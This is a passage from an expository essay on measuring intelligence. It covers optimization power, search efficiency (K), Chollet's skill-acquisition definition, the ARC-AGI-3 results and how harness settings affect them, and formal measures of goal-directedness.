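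The division also answers an objection about wealth. In *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines that Bill Gates gives him ten billion dollars. Muehlhauser could then achieve far more goals in far more environments, but nobody would say that he had become more intelligent. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) makes the same point by comparing two agents that are equally good at getting what they want. The one that needs far fewer resources seems more intelligent.

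The gift of money is a problem for Legg and Hutter's one-line definition but not for their formula. In the formula, an agent is only a rule for choosing actions, so the money is part of the environment and doesn't change the agent's score.

However, dividing by resources overcorrects. Suppose Muehlhauser spends $10,000 on a project before the gift and achieves 20 bits. After the gift, he spends the whole ten billion dollars and achieves 40 bits, a result about a million times rarer. His bits per dollar fall by a factor of 500,000, so by this measure the gift has made him much less intelligent, which is as odd as saying it made him more intelligent.

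The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that dividing by resources "makes little sense", and recommended describing how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs. Yudkowsky agreed that division is "a very naive method" and gave an example in which one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed. If testing a candidate took one operation, blind search could achieve about 40 bits with a trillion operations, and doubling the operations would add only one bit.

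Yudkowsky said he might have to settle for an ordering, in which one system is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. This solves the problem of the gift, because we would compare Muehlhauser only with other people who have ten billion dollars. It leaves some pairs unranked, for instance if one system does better with few resources and the other with many. A reader suggested treating the ability to use additional resources as a separate dimension of intelligence.

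### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, proposed a measure that compares costs instead of dividing bits by cost. They study problem solving in organisms without brains as well as in animals, so they wanted a benchmark that does not assume a human or animal mind. They chose blind search:

K = log₁₀ (expected cost of blind search ÷ expected cost for the agent)

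An agent that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each additional point means the agent reaches the goal at a tenth of the cost. K always refers to a particular problem, which is defined by the possible states, the moves between them and their costs, the impossible moves, how the agent evaluates states, and how many steps it looks ahead. The comparison is fair only if the blind searcher faces the same impossible moves and the same costs as the agent.

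Suppose one planner needs 20 simulations on average to find a working plan for the hospital, and another needs 200. A third person already has a working plan from last year.

| | Average trials | Optimization power (bits) | Bits per trial | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind search | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Slower planner | 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Faster planner | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Stored plan | 1 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

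Optimization power is the same for all four. The last two columns rank them in the same order, but the rankings would differ if the problems did. Suppose a planner needs 20,000 trials to hit a target of one in a million. That is 50 times better than blind search, so K is 1.7, the same as for the faster planner in the table. But its bits per trial are 500 times lower, because that ratio doesn't adjust for the difficulty of the problem as K does.

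If every trial uses the same amount of resources, K is optimization power minus the logarithm of the number of trials. The faster planner has 10 bits of power, and the base-2 logarithm of 20 is about 4.3, so the difference is about 5.6 bits, or 1.7 on the decimal scale. The formula also gives sensible results for Yudkowsky's two minds. If testing a candidate takes one operation, the mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations has a K of about 0, because blind search would do as well. The mind that achieves 80 bits with two trillion operations has a K of nearly 12 on the decimal scale.

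The two approaches disagree sharply about evolution. Yudkowsky rates it near zero because he compares it with human engineers, but it scores highly on K, which compares it with blind search. Natural selection keeps partial successes and builds on them, whereas assembling atoms at random would practically never produce a rabbit. If blind search needed even 10¹⁰⁰ trials to produce some organism and evolution needed 10⁴⁴, evolution's K would be 56.

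### An amoeba and a flatworm

Chis-Ciure and Levin calculated K for two organisms. The first is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that finds food by following a chemical signal. They assumed the food is 100 micrometers away, about ten times the length of the cell. An amoeba that follows the signal gets there in about 100 seconds. To estimate the time for a cell that wanders at random, they squared the distance and divided it by a measured rate of random movement, 30 to 40 square micrometers per minute, which gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. The amoeba is therefore 150 to 200 times faster than a randomly wandering cell, and its K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

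This estimate is fairly robust. Chis-Ciure and Levin note that another common formula for random movement gives half the time for the blind searcher, which lowers K only to between 1.88 and 2.00.

Their other organism is the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*, which can regrow its head. In an experiment from earlier work, biologists kept worms in water with barium chloride. About 83% of the worms lost their heads within 72 hours. They then grew new heads that tolerated barium, and had finished by day 37. The activity of some 2,700 gene transcripts, about 2% of the total, differed between the new heads and normal ones.

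For the blind search, Chis-Ciure and Levin assumed that tolerance requires changing just ten of those 2,700 transcripts. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. They also assumed that the worm has 100,000 stem cells, each trying a new combination every 30 hours. Trying every combination would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. The worm took 37 days, so its K is about 21.

Chis-Ciure and Levin call these assumptions conservative and treat 21 as a lower bound. In some respects they are, because a search through all of the worm's genes would take even longer. But the figure depends heavily on there being ten transcripts, a number they assumed rather than measured. With five, the same calculation gives a K of about 8.6. They also assumed in effect that only one combination works. If a million did, K would fall by another six points. Their blind search also counts a partly successful combination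 as a failure, although a cell that copes slightly better with barium presumably has a better chance of surviving. The specific value of 21 therefore means little, though the calculation does support the claim that the worm doesn't try gene combinations at random.

K is also a poor basis for comparing agents that face different problems. The faster hospital planner scores 1.7, which is lower than the amoeba's score, and even the stored plan scores less than a point above the amoeba. Nobody can score above 3 on the hospital problem, because one trial is the minimum. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that the choice of problem matters. They write that the blind search for a small brain circuit could cover connection strengths, neurons' firing rates or whole sequences of signals, and that each choice would change K. They see an advantage in the fact that researchers have to state such choices openly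 to use the formula. This makes the choices easier to criticize but doesn't help anyone decide between them.

### The stored plan and the lookup table

The person with last year's plan in a drawer gets the highest possible K without searching. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* described a similar case, in which someone tells the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now bring about far more than Einstein can, purely because he knows the password, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

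Ned Block imagined an extreme case. Programmers write out every sensible conversation of up to an hour, and a machine looks up the conversation so far and produces the next line. Anyone who talked to it would think it was intelligent. Block thought that the machine had no intelligence of its own and that any intelligence it displayed was its programmers'. If he was right, we cannot tell from behavior alone whether a system is intelligent.

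If the table isn't intelligent because it doesn't search, then neither is someone who solves an equation without trial and error. Newell and Simon reported that a chess master may rely on about 50,000 stored patterns, and they counted storing knowledge among the main ways to become more intelligent.

A better reply is that the table uses an enormous amount of memory. One stored plan takes up hardly any space, but it works for only one situation. If 100 yes-or-no facts could affect which plan is best, a complete table would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. The table is therefore extremely inefficient if the measure counts memory and not just trials. Counting memory would rule out Block's machine in practice, though it doesn't help with the drawer.

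One can also count the trials it took to find the stored plan. Suppose blind search took 1,000 trials to find it. If the hospital uses the plan once, the total is 1,001 trials and K is about 0. If it uses the plan 100 times, the average is 11 trials per use and K is nearly 2. With further use, K approaches 3. But it seems strange that a stored plan should become more intelligent the more often the hospital uses it.

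If past search counts, we also have to decide how far back to count. The faster planner has had an education, and her brain is the product of evolution. If her score included evolution's 3.85 billion years of search, she would look no more efficient than evolution itself. The same question arises for an AI system that uses little compute to answer but used a lot in training. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky notes that the programmers had to build Deep Blue only once, while Deep Blue had to find good moves in every game. The programmers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves, so a builder and the thing it builds can have very different abilities.

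The resources a system uses now matter most for predicting what it will do next, since earlier ones are already spent. Deciding whether the system or its makers deserve the credit requires counting the resources used in the past too. *Optimization* suggests another measure, the amount of earlier design work it would take to get the same result with the same resources or fewer.

Changing the problem can reveal much of the difference without any accounting. If the hospital loses two of its operating theatres, last year's plan in the drawer may no longer work, while the faster planner may again need only about 20 trials. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) build on a definition of intelligence that they attribute to the psychologist William James, namely reaching a fixed goal by variable means. They cite the flatworms as an example because the worms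 had never encountered barium in their history. The worms also lose their tolerance after 30 days in fresh water, and a second dose of barium then destroys their heads within 24 hours. That suggests they have no ready-made response to barium, although evolution may well have given them a general method for dealing with damaged cells. Learning efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains from its experience and prior knowledge, is a separate measure.

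### Which resource and which baseline

Counting trials favors people who think for a long time between them. Suppose one planner needs 20 simulations and thinks for a day before each, while another needs 200 but runs them all in an afternoon. The first is ten times as efficient in simulations, but takes 20 days. To combine simulations and days into one measure, someone has to decide how many simulations a day is worth. Economists would use market prices, but Yudkowsky objects that this only passes the valuation on to investors, who may be stupid. Market prices also can't be used to measure how intelligent an entire economy is, since the economy sets them.

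Chis-Ciure and Levin recommend counting physical work, such as the energy a cell uses, but in both of their examples they count seconds. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes a set of unfamiliar games for testing AI systems, counts only actions. The paper's reasons are that fewer actions usually mean less data and less exposure to danger, and that actions can be counted for both humans and machines. But the score includes no penalty for computation, however much a machine uses before each action.

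*ARC-AGI-3* also replaces blind search with human performance as the baseline. This makes the scores easier to interpret but loses the neutrality that Chis-Ciure and Levin wanted. Yudkowsky observes that people use a human baseline without noticing. When a solution looks obvious to us, we give a machine no credit for finding it, even if a chimpanzee never could.

Optimization power depends on a baseline too. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compares an outcome with a default distribution, which is what we would expect if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. If the hospital's usual routine already reaches the target half the time, the manager's success counts as only one bit instead of ten. Whether the blind searcher can repeat plans matters much less. Without repeats, it needs about 909 trials instead of 1,000, which lowers the faster planner's K from 1.70 to 1.66.

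Dividing by resources can give a very small device a misleadingly high score. A thermostat has two options, heating on or off. If only one is right, choosing it earns one bit in a single trial, which is twice as many bits per trial as the faster planner achieves. Per unit of energy, the thermostat's advantage can be made arbitrarily large by shrinking the device. K avoids this problem. Blind search would need two trials on average, so the thermostat's K is only 0.3. Using less energy per trial doesn't raise K, because it reduces the energy used by the thermostat and by blind search by the same factor.

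Yudkowsky can exclude the thermostat because it works in only one domain, but this relies on the requirement of breadth, not on efficiency. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* suggests making the definition more precise by testing agents on a standard range of goals and environments and subtracting a penalty for the resources they use. Tiny devices would not win by default under this scoring, since they would achieve hardly any of the goals. But someone would have to choose the goals, the environments and the size of the penalty. The test would also give more weight to what people care about, such as whether an AI can do science, so it would not be the neutral measure that Legg and Hutter attempted.

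### Writing the cost into the goal

Some critics think a definition of intelligence doesn't need to mention efficiency, because efficiency can be part of the goal. A commenter under *How to measure optimisation power* argued that Yudkowsky's measure already accounts for computing time and memory, since an AI that spends all its time calculating won't get anything done.

This works well if there is a deadline. Suppose the manager has to present a working plan tonight and has time for only 50 simulations. If each method's chance of success stays the same from trial to trial, the faster planner succeeds about 92% of the time, the slower planner 22% and blind search 5%. An ordinary measure of success then ranks them correctly without a separate term for search effort.

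*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) likewise gives efficiency only instrumental value. It defines intelligence as what an agent can do at a given time and how well it adapts when demands change. Efficiency matters only if it improves either of these, so an agent with resources to spare might be wasteful without being less intelligent.

The argument applies only to the resources that the goal includes. Without the deadline, all three would eventually succeed, and the goal would give no reason to prefer one to another. A machine that used a power station's entire output to find the plan would be just as good if the goal were only to shorten the waiting list. To penalize the machine for using so much electricity, someone has to decide how much electricity a shorter list is worth, which means choosing a goal.

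## Intelligence as efficient learning: Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a learner gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. Reusing last year's plan from the hospital manager's drawer gets the highest possible score for search efficiency, but it earns no credit under Chollet's definition.

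### Buying skill

Chollet argues that skill at a task does not show that a system is intelligent, because its builders can give it that skill, for example by building in knowledge. An engineer who works out how to solve one type of IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program has used intelligence, but Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof.

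Builders can also give a program skill by supplying it with more data. With unlimited examples of a video game, a program can store a good action for each of many situations, then at every move look up the stored situation most like the current one. It may play very well without learning anything useful for another game.

Chollet thought that the neural networks of 2019 worked much like this. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and could beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people well below champion level took only days to find reliable ways to beat it. It also played a restricted version of the game, with only 16 of the more than 100 characters.

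We can usually infer a person's intelligence from their skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that also help with other tasks. The inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill in some other way.

### The formula

Chollet distinguishes the learner from what it produces, a "skill program" that handles one task, such as a trained network that plays one game. Skill belongs to the program, and intelligence belongs to the learner. For a single task, his formula is roughly:

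intelligence = skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full version averages this over a chosen range of tasks, weighting each by how much the evaluator values it, and over the courses of training the learner might go through.

Chollet measures the last three quantities against the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that program already in the learner before training. Experience is the total, over all training steps, of the relevant information that each step offers and the learner does not yet have. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution still missing given the untrained learner and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. If that program also passes the test, the difficulty is zero, and the task adds nothing to the learner's score.

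Suppose two learners become equally good at scheduling operations, one from 100 past schedules and the other from 10,000. Both start with a fifth of the solution, and each schedule offers them another 0.8% of it. The builders of a third learner put in nine-tenths of the solution, so it needs only ten schedules. Its generalization difficulty can be at most 0.1, because only a tenth of the solution was missing. If skill counts as 1 for all three, the scores are:

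| Learner | Schedules | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow | 10,000 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Prepared | 10 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The fast learner scores about 80 times as high as the slow one. The prepared learner sees the fewest schedules but scores only a fifth as high as the fast learner, because most of its skill came from its builders.

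Chollet measures experience by how much new information the learner gets, not just by the number of examples. He imagines a fast learner that absorbs everything it needs in the first ten steps of a course, and a slow one that needs 90 more. The 90 extra steps count as experience only for the slow learner, because they contain nothing new for the fast one.

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, so it is uncomputable and depends on the reference machine. The choice of machine matters less here, though, because complexity appears in ratios instead of an exponent. A difference of ten bits barely changes a ratio if the solution is thousands of bits long.

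Chollet also gives up on a universal measure. He thinks that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and that even human intelligence is quite specialized. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. He considers the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective", so someone has to decide which tasks matter before measuring anything. The learner has no part in that decision. Chollet assumes that it tries to become skilled at whatever task it gets, and says that he does not attempt to model why.

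One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. The doubt seems right about ordinary usage, since we would probably call a brilliant diagnostician intelligent even if she had taken twice as long as her colleagues to learn medicine. But Chollet offers his definition only as a guide for research.

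### The price of a skill and the price of a plan

Search efficiency measures the resources used to find one plan, whereas skill-acquisition efficiency measures the resources used to acquire a skill that can produce many plans. Chollet's formula gives the plan in the drawer a score of zero because the whole solution was there from the start, leaving nothing to learn.

The two measures can also differ in the other direction. A program might learn scheduling from 100 examples and then test a million candidate schedules every morning. It would do well on Chollet's measure and badly on search efficiency. His measure leaves out computation, time, energy and risk, though he lists all four as possible additions.

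His definition partly settles how far back to count past search. A learner's priors include any relevant information it starts with, whether from evolution or from a programmer. The hospital planner's brain therefore counts against her only to the extent that it already contained part of the solution, even though evolution took billions of years to produce it.

### From colored grids to games without instructions

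To compare people and machines fairly, Chollet wanted a test that relies only on knowledge everyone has. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. This requires only what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, a basic grasp of objects, agents, small numbers and geometry that people seem to have from birth. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing solutions doesn't help.

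According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests, AI systems mostly scored below 20% on the original version until 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. Both versions eventually ran into the problem that Chollet had described. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* says the foundation believes that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 correctly used ARC's number codes for colors in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score came from that data.

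ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The instructions for AI models begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. If the human needed 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. An AI that needs fewer actions than the human gets a small bonus, but the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%.

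When ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is far above average. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that human-like efficiency is not a standard for good reasoning, and that even similar sequences of moves don't prove that a person and a model formed the same ideas.

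### Working out a goal and choosing one

ARC Prize lists "goal-setting" among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, and describes it as identifying desirable future states without explicit instructions. This is goal inference rather than goal selection, because the designers of each game decided in advance what counts as winning, and the player only has to work out what they decided. An earlier report by the foundation, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), used the better term "goal acquisition".

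Goal inference has a right answer, and the game provides evidence about it. If a player thinks the aim is to collect all the blue squares, and the level continues after the last one, the player knows the guess was wrong. The end of a level works like a reward in Legg and Hutter's framework. The hospital manager can likewise infer from the payments for closed entries that the government wants a shorter list. She may be right about that without having considered whether a shorter list is worth wanting, and the payments give her no evidence about whether it is.

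A player who understood how to win but preferred to arrange the squares in a pleasing pattern would score zero. Players set some goals of their own, such as finding out what a key does, but these are instrumental to winning.

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) consider the ability to create new goals a human trait that intelligence does not require. They argue that a program that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. On their view, ARC-AGI-3 can test intelligence without testing goal selection.

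### From half a percent to a hundred

At the release in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the best result as 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, when the second-best of ten human players still set the standard. ARC Prize revised its paper in April with an easier standard, and the revised table has Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in first place with 0.50%. The main results since then, all on a set of 55 private games, are:

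| Date (2026) | Model | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own memory features | 99.9% |

The July figure comes from ARC Prize's post *Claude Opus 5*. The previous record was 7.8%, and ARC Prize credited the jump to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raised the possibility that some of the jump came from training for the test's format, since Opus 5 was Anthropic's first model released after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game with a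 less familiar combination of rules. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

Other companies have since caught up with OpenAI's Astra. ARC Prize's results table lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. But a model that does well on the grids can still do poorly on the games. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3.

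### Where the measured system ends

The two scores for Astra come from the same model with different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen, sends its moves to the game and controls what the model can access from earlier in the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes Astra selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

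OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

Memory affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

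Astra's score depends on where one draws the line between agent and environment. It is 62.7% if the agent is the model and its notes, and 99.9% if the agent includes the memory features. ARC Prize's human testers kept their memories, and a person who forgot every thought after each move and had only notes to go by would presumably do worse too. The Provider Adapter harness is therefore fairer for comparisons with people, while the Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies.

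Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. He accepts general settings available to all users, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. This fits his definition, because knowledge of the games is a prior supplied by someone else, while memory lets a system keep what it has learned for itself.

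An experiment by ARC Prize shows why the distinction matters. A harness designed by researchers at Duke University raised the score of Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but the score stayed at 0% in another. The researchers had built in a strategy that worked for only some games.

A harness called PRO-LONG is harder to classify, because it let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game, Astra wrote one program to find its way and later added others to handle combat and moving patrols. These programs are almost exactly what Chollet calls skill programs. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together, since the human testers could not run code.

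### Why ARC Prize does not call it general intelligence

With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need more actions than people even after they learned to solve the games. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's president Greg Kamradt called the model a "meaningful step change", partly because of how efficiently it learns.

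ARC Prize nevertheless does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and ARC Prize said at launch that a top score would not prove AGI. Chollet's definition supports this caution because it treats intelligence as always relative to a range of tasks. On that view, a perfect score on 55 games is evidence of ability at similar games, but much weaker evidence of an ability to run a hospital.

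The score also covers only part of Chollet's formula. It counts the actions a system takes in a game, a rough measure of experience, but doesn't account for the knowledge the system brings from training. New games limit how much that knowledge can help, but nobody has measured how much it still helps. Astra may be a very efficient learner, or it may have started with more of the solution than the human testers did.

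The score also doesn't account for cost. Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Measured by cost, Astra was roughly 27 times less efficient than people, even though it needed fewer actions.

ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation. Such a test might have no win condition for the system to discover, but someone would still have to decide which innovations were worth making.

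## What it takes for a system to have a goal

A score for goal attainment depends on which goal the tester compares the results with. Legg and Hutter set the goal by stipulating that every agent pursues reward, and ARC Prize tells its test-takers to win. Outside a test, somebody has to work out whether a system is trying to do anything and, if so, what.

Finding a goal that fits a system's behavior doesn't show that the system has that goal, because some goal fits any behavior. Theorists often describe goals with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers more. For any behavior, one can define a utility function that assigns 1 to that behavior and 0 to everything else, so that the behavior maximizes the function. By this standard, a stone on the ground perfectly attains the goal of lying still. If it could have been in any of a million places and its goal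 is to be in this one, it has about 20 bits of optimization power.

The triviality problem is that if every system perfectly attains some goal, attaining goals does not distinguish a chess master from a stone. Leike and Hutter's proof that every agent is Pareto optimal uses the same trick.

A more detailed account of a system's internal workings does not solve the problem by itself. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask when one can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a decision problem it is solving. Even a machine with no outputs can have such an interpretation, in which it "acts" on a world it cannot affect.

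### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose view has influenced many AI researchers, argued that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it will do. He called this way of treating a system the intentional stance. It is most useful when a system is too complicated to predict from physics or from its design. Hardly anyone can follow a chess computer's calculations, but if we assume it wants to win, we can predict that it will take an undefended queen. We aren't justified in ascribing goals to a stone, because we can already predict from physics that it will stay where it is.

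Whether a goal "helps" depends on what else the observer knows. A physicist who knew the state of every atom in a mouse could predict its path without mentioning cheese, but we would not conclude that the mouse had no interest in cheese. The physicist would also miss that the goal explains why this mouse, another mouse and a robot mouse made of quite different parts would all turn left if the cheese moved left.

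A harder objection is that several goals can predict the same behavior equally well. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and whether it would still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only shows how well a model fits a system.

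Experiments such as swapping the cheese for other food or feeding the mouse beforehand can rule out some of the candidates. But some finer distinctions will always remain untested, so a claim about a system's goal is at best correct at a certain level of detail. That is often enough. For example, someone who wants to keep mice out of the pantry doesn't need to know which cheese they prefer.

### A mouse, some cheese and a coin

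*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right square. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes to it 80% of the time.

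The calculation starts with a hypothesis about the goal. Here, the utility U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

The next step is to predict how a mouse with this goal would behave. Such a mouse might be clumsy, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every possible level of success. For each level, they choose the most random behavior that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name. In this example, the probability of each move is proportional to e^(βU), where β indicates how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. If β is 0, the mouse moves at random. If β is ln 2, or about 0.69, the move to the cheese has a weight of 2 and the other move a weight of ½, so the mouse goes to the cheese 2 ÷ 2½ = 80% of the time. This prediction best matches the actual mouse.

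Finally, one scores the prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did, and subtracts the score for a coin toss:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. The same calculation works for other behaviors and other goals:

| Behavior | Score for the goal "get the cheese" | Score for the goal "be on the right" |
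|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always goes right is perfectly predictable, but assuming it wants cheese doesn't help predict its behavior. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, because neither result looks accidental. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such a mouse could get a negative score instead. A stone scores 0 for any goal because it has only one option, which leaves nothing to predict.

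The last column shows how the triviality problem can return. If testers may choose any goal, they can give the mouse that always goes right the maximum score for the goal of being on the right. More generally, any system that does not act randomly gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting testers leave the system's own actions out of the goal and consider only certain outcomes, such as who ends up with the cheese. Another option is to penalize complicated utility functions. Either way, someone has to make a choice that affects the score, and a system pursuing an outcome nobody thought of will get a misleadingly low score.

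A score of 0 is also ambiguous. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a maze that has none. Nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese, so it scores 0 even if it searches every corner. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score measures evidence of a goal, and that a system may have a goal without showing evidence of it.

Other agents make the measure harder to apply. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse that competes for the cheese and watches what the first one does. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Predicting either mouse requires knowing what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes impractical.

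### Would it act differently?

A system's behavior may not reveal whether it succeeds on purpose or by luck. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would probably change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper therefore defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently.

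They too use a mouse between two squares, but this one stands on ice. It reaches the side it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If it chooses left, its chance is 30%.

Suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse ends up on the wrong side 75% of the time, and gives it enough trials to notice. A mouse that wants the cheese should start choosing left, which now gives it the 70% chance, while a mouse with a habit of going right will keep going right. Before the change, both behaved identically, so nobody could have told them apart by watching.

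This test also excludes the stone, which would lie still whatever the result. The thermostat is not an agent by this definition either. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, a thermostat that is already built will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems that learn from rewards, because the training process adapts to a different world but the finished system generally does not.

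Some finished systems adapt while they work. AI systems that do well on ARC-AGI-3 have to find out what each key does as they play, so they would presumably cope if someone swapped the keys between games.

The test's main drawback is practical, because the experimenter must be able to change the effects of the system's actions, and the system must have a chance to learn of the change. This is easy in a simulation but hard in a hospital. Still, the test makes it clearer what having a goal means than a good fit with past behavior does. MacDermott and colleagues also suggest that such experiments might distinguish true goals from those that only happen to fit past behavior.

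### Able but not willing

Definitions of AI agents tend to overlook that a system may have a goal but pursue it halfheartedly. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven influential definitions. Four describe what an agent can do, and only one, from 1997, mentions an agent pursuing its own agenda. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) likewise defines goal-directed behavior as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives.

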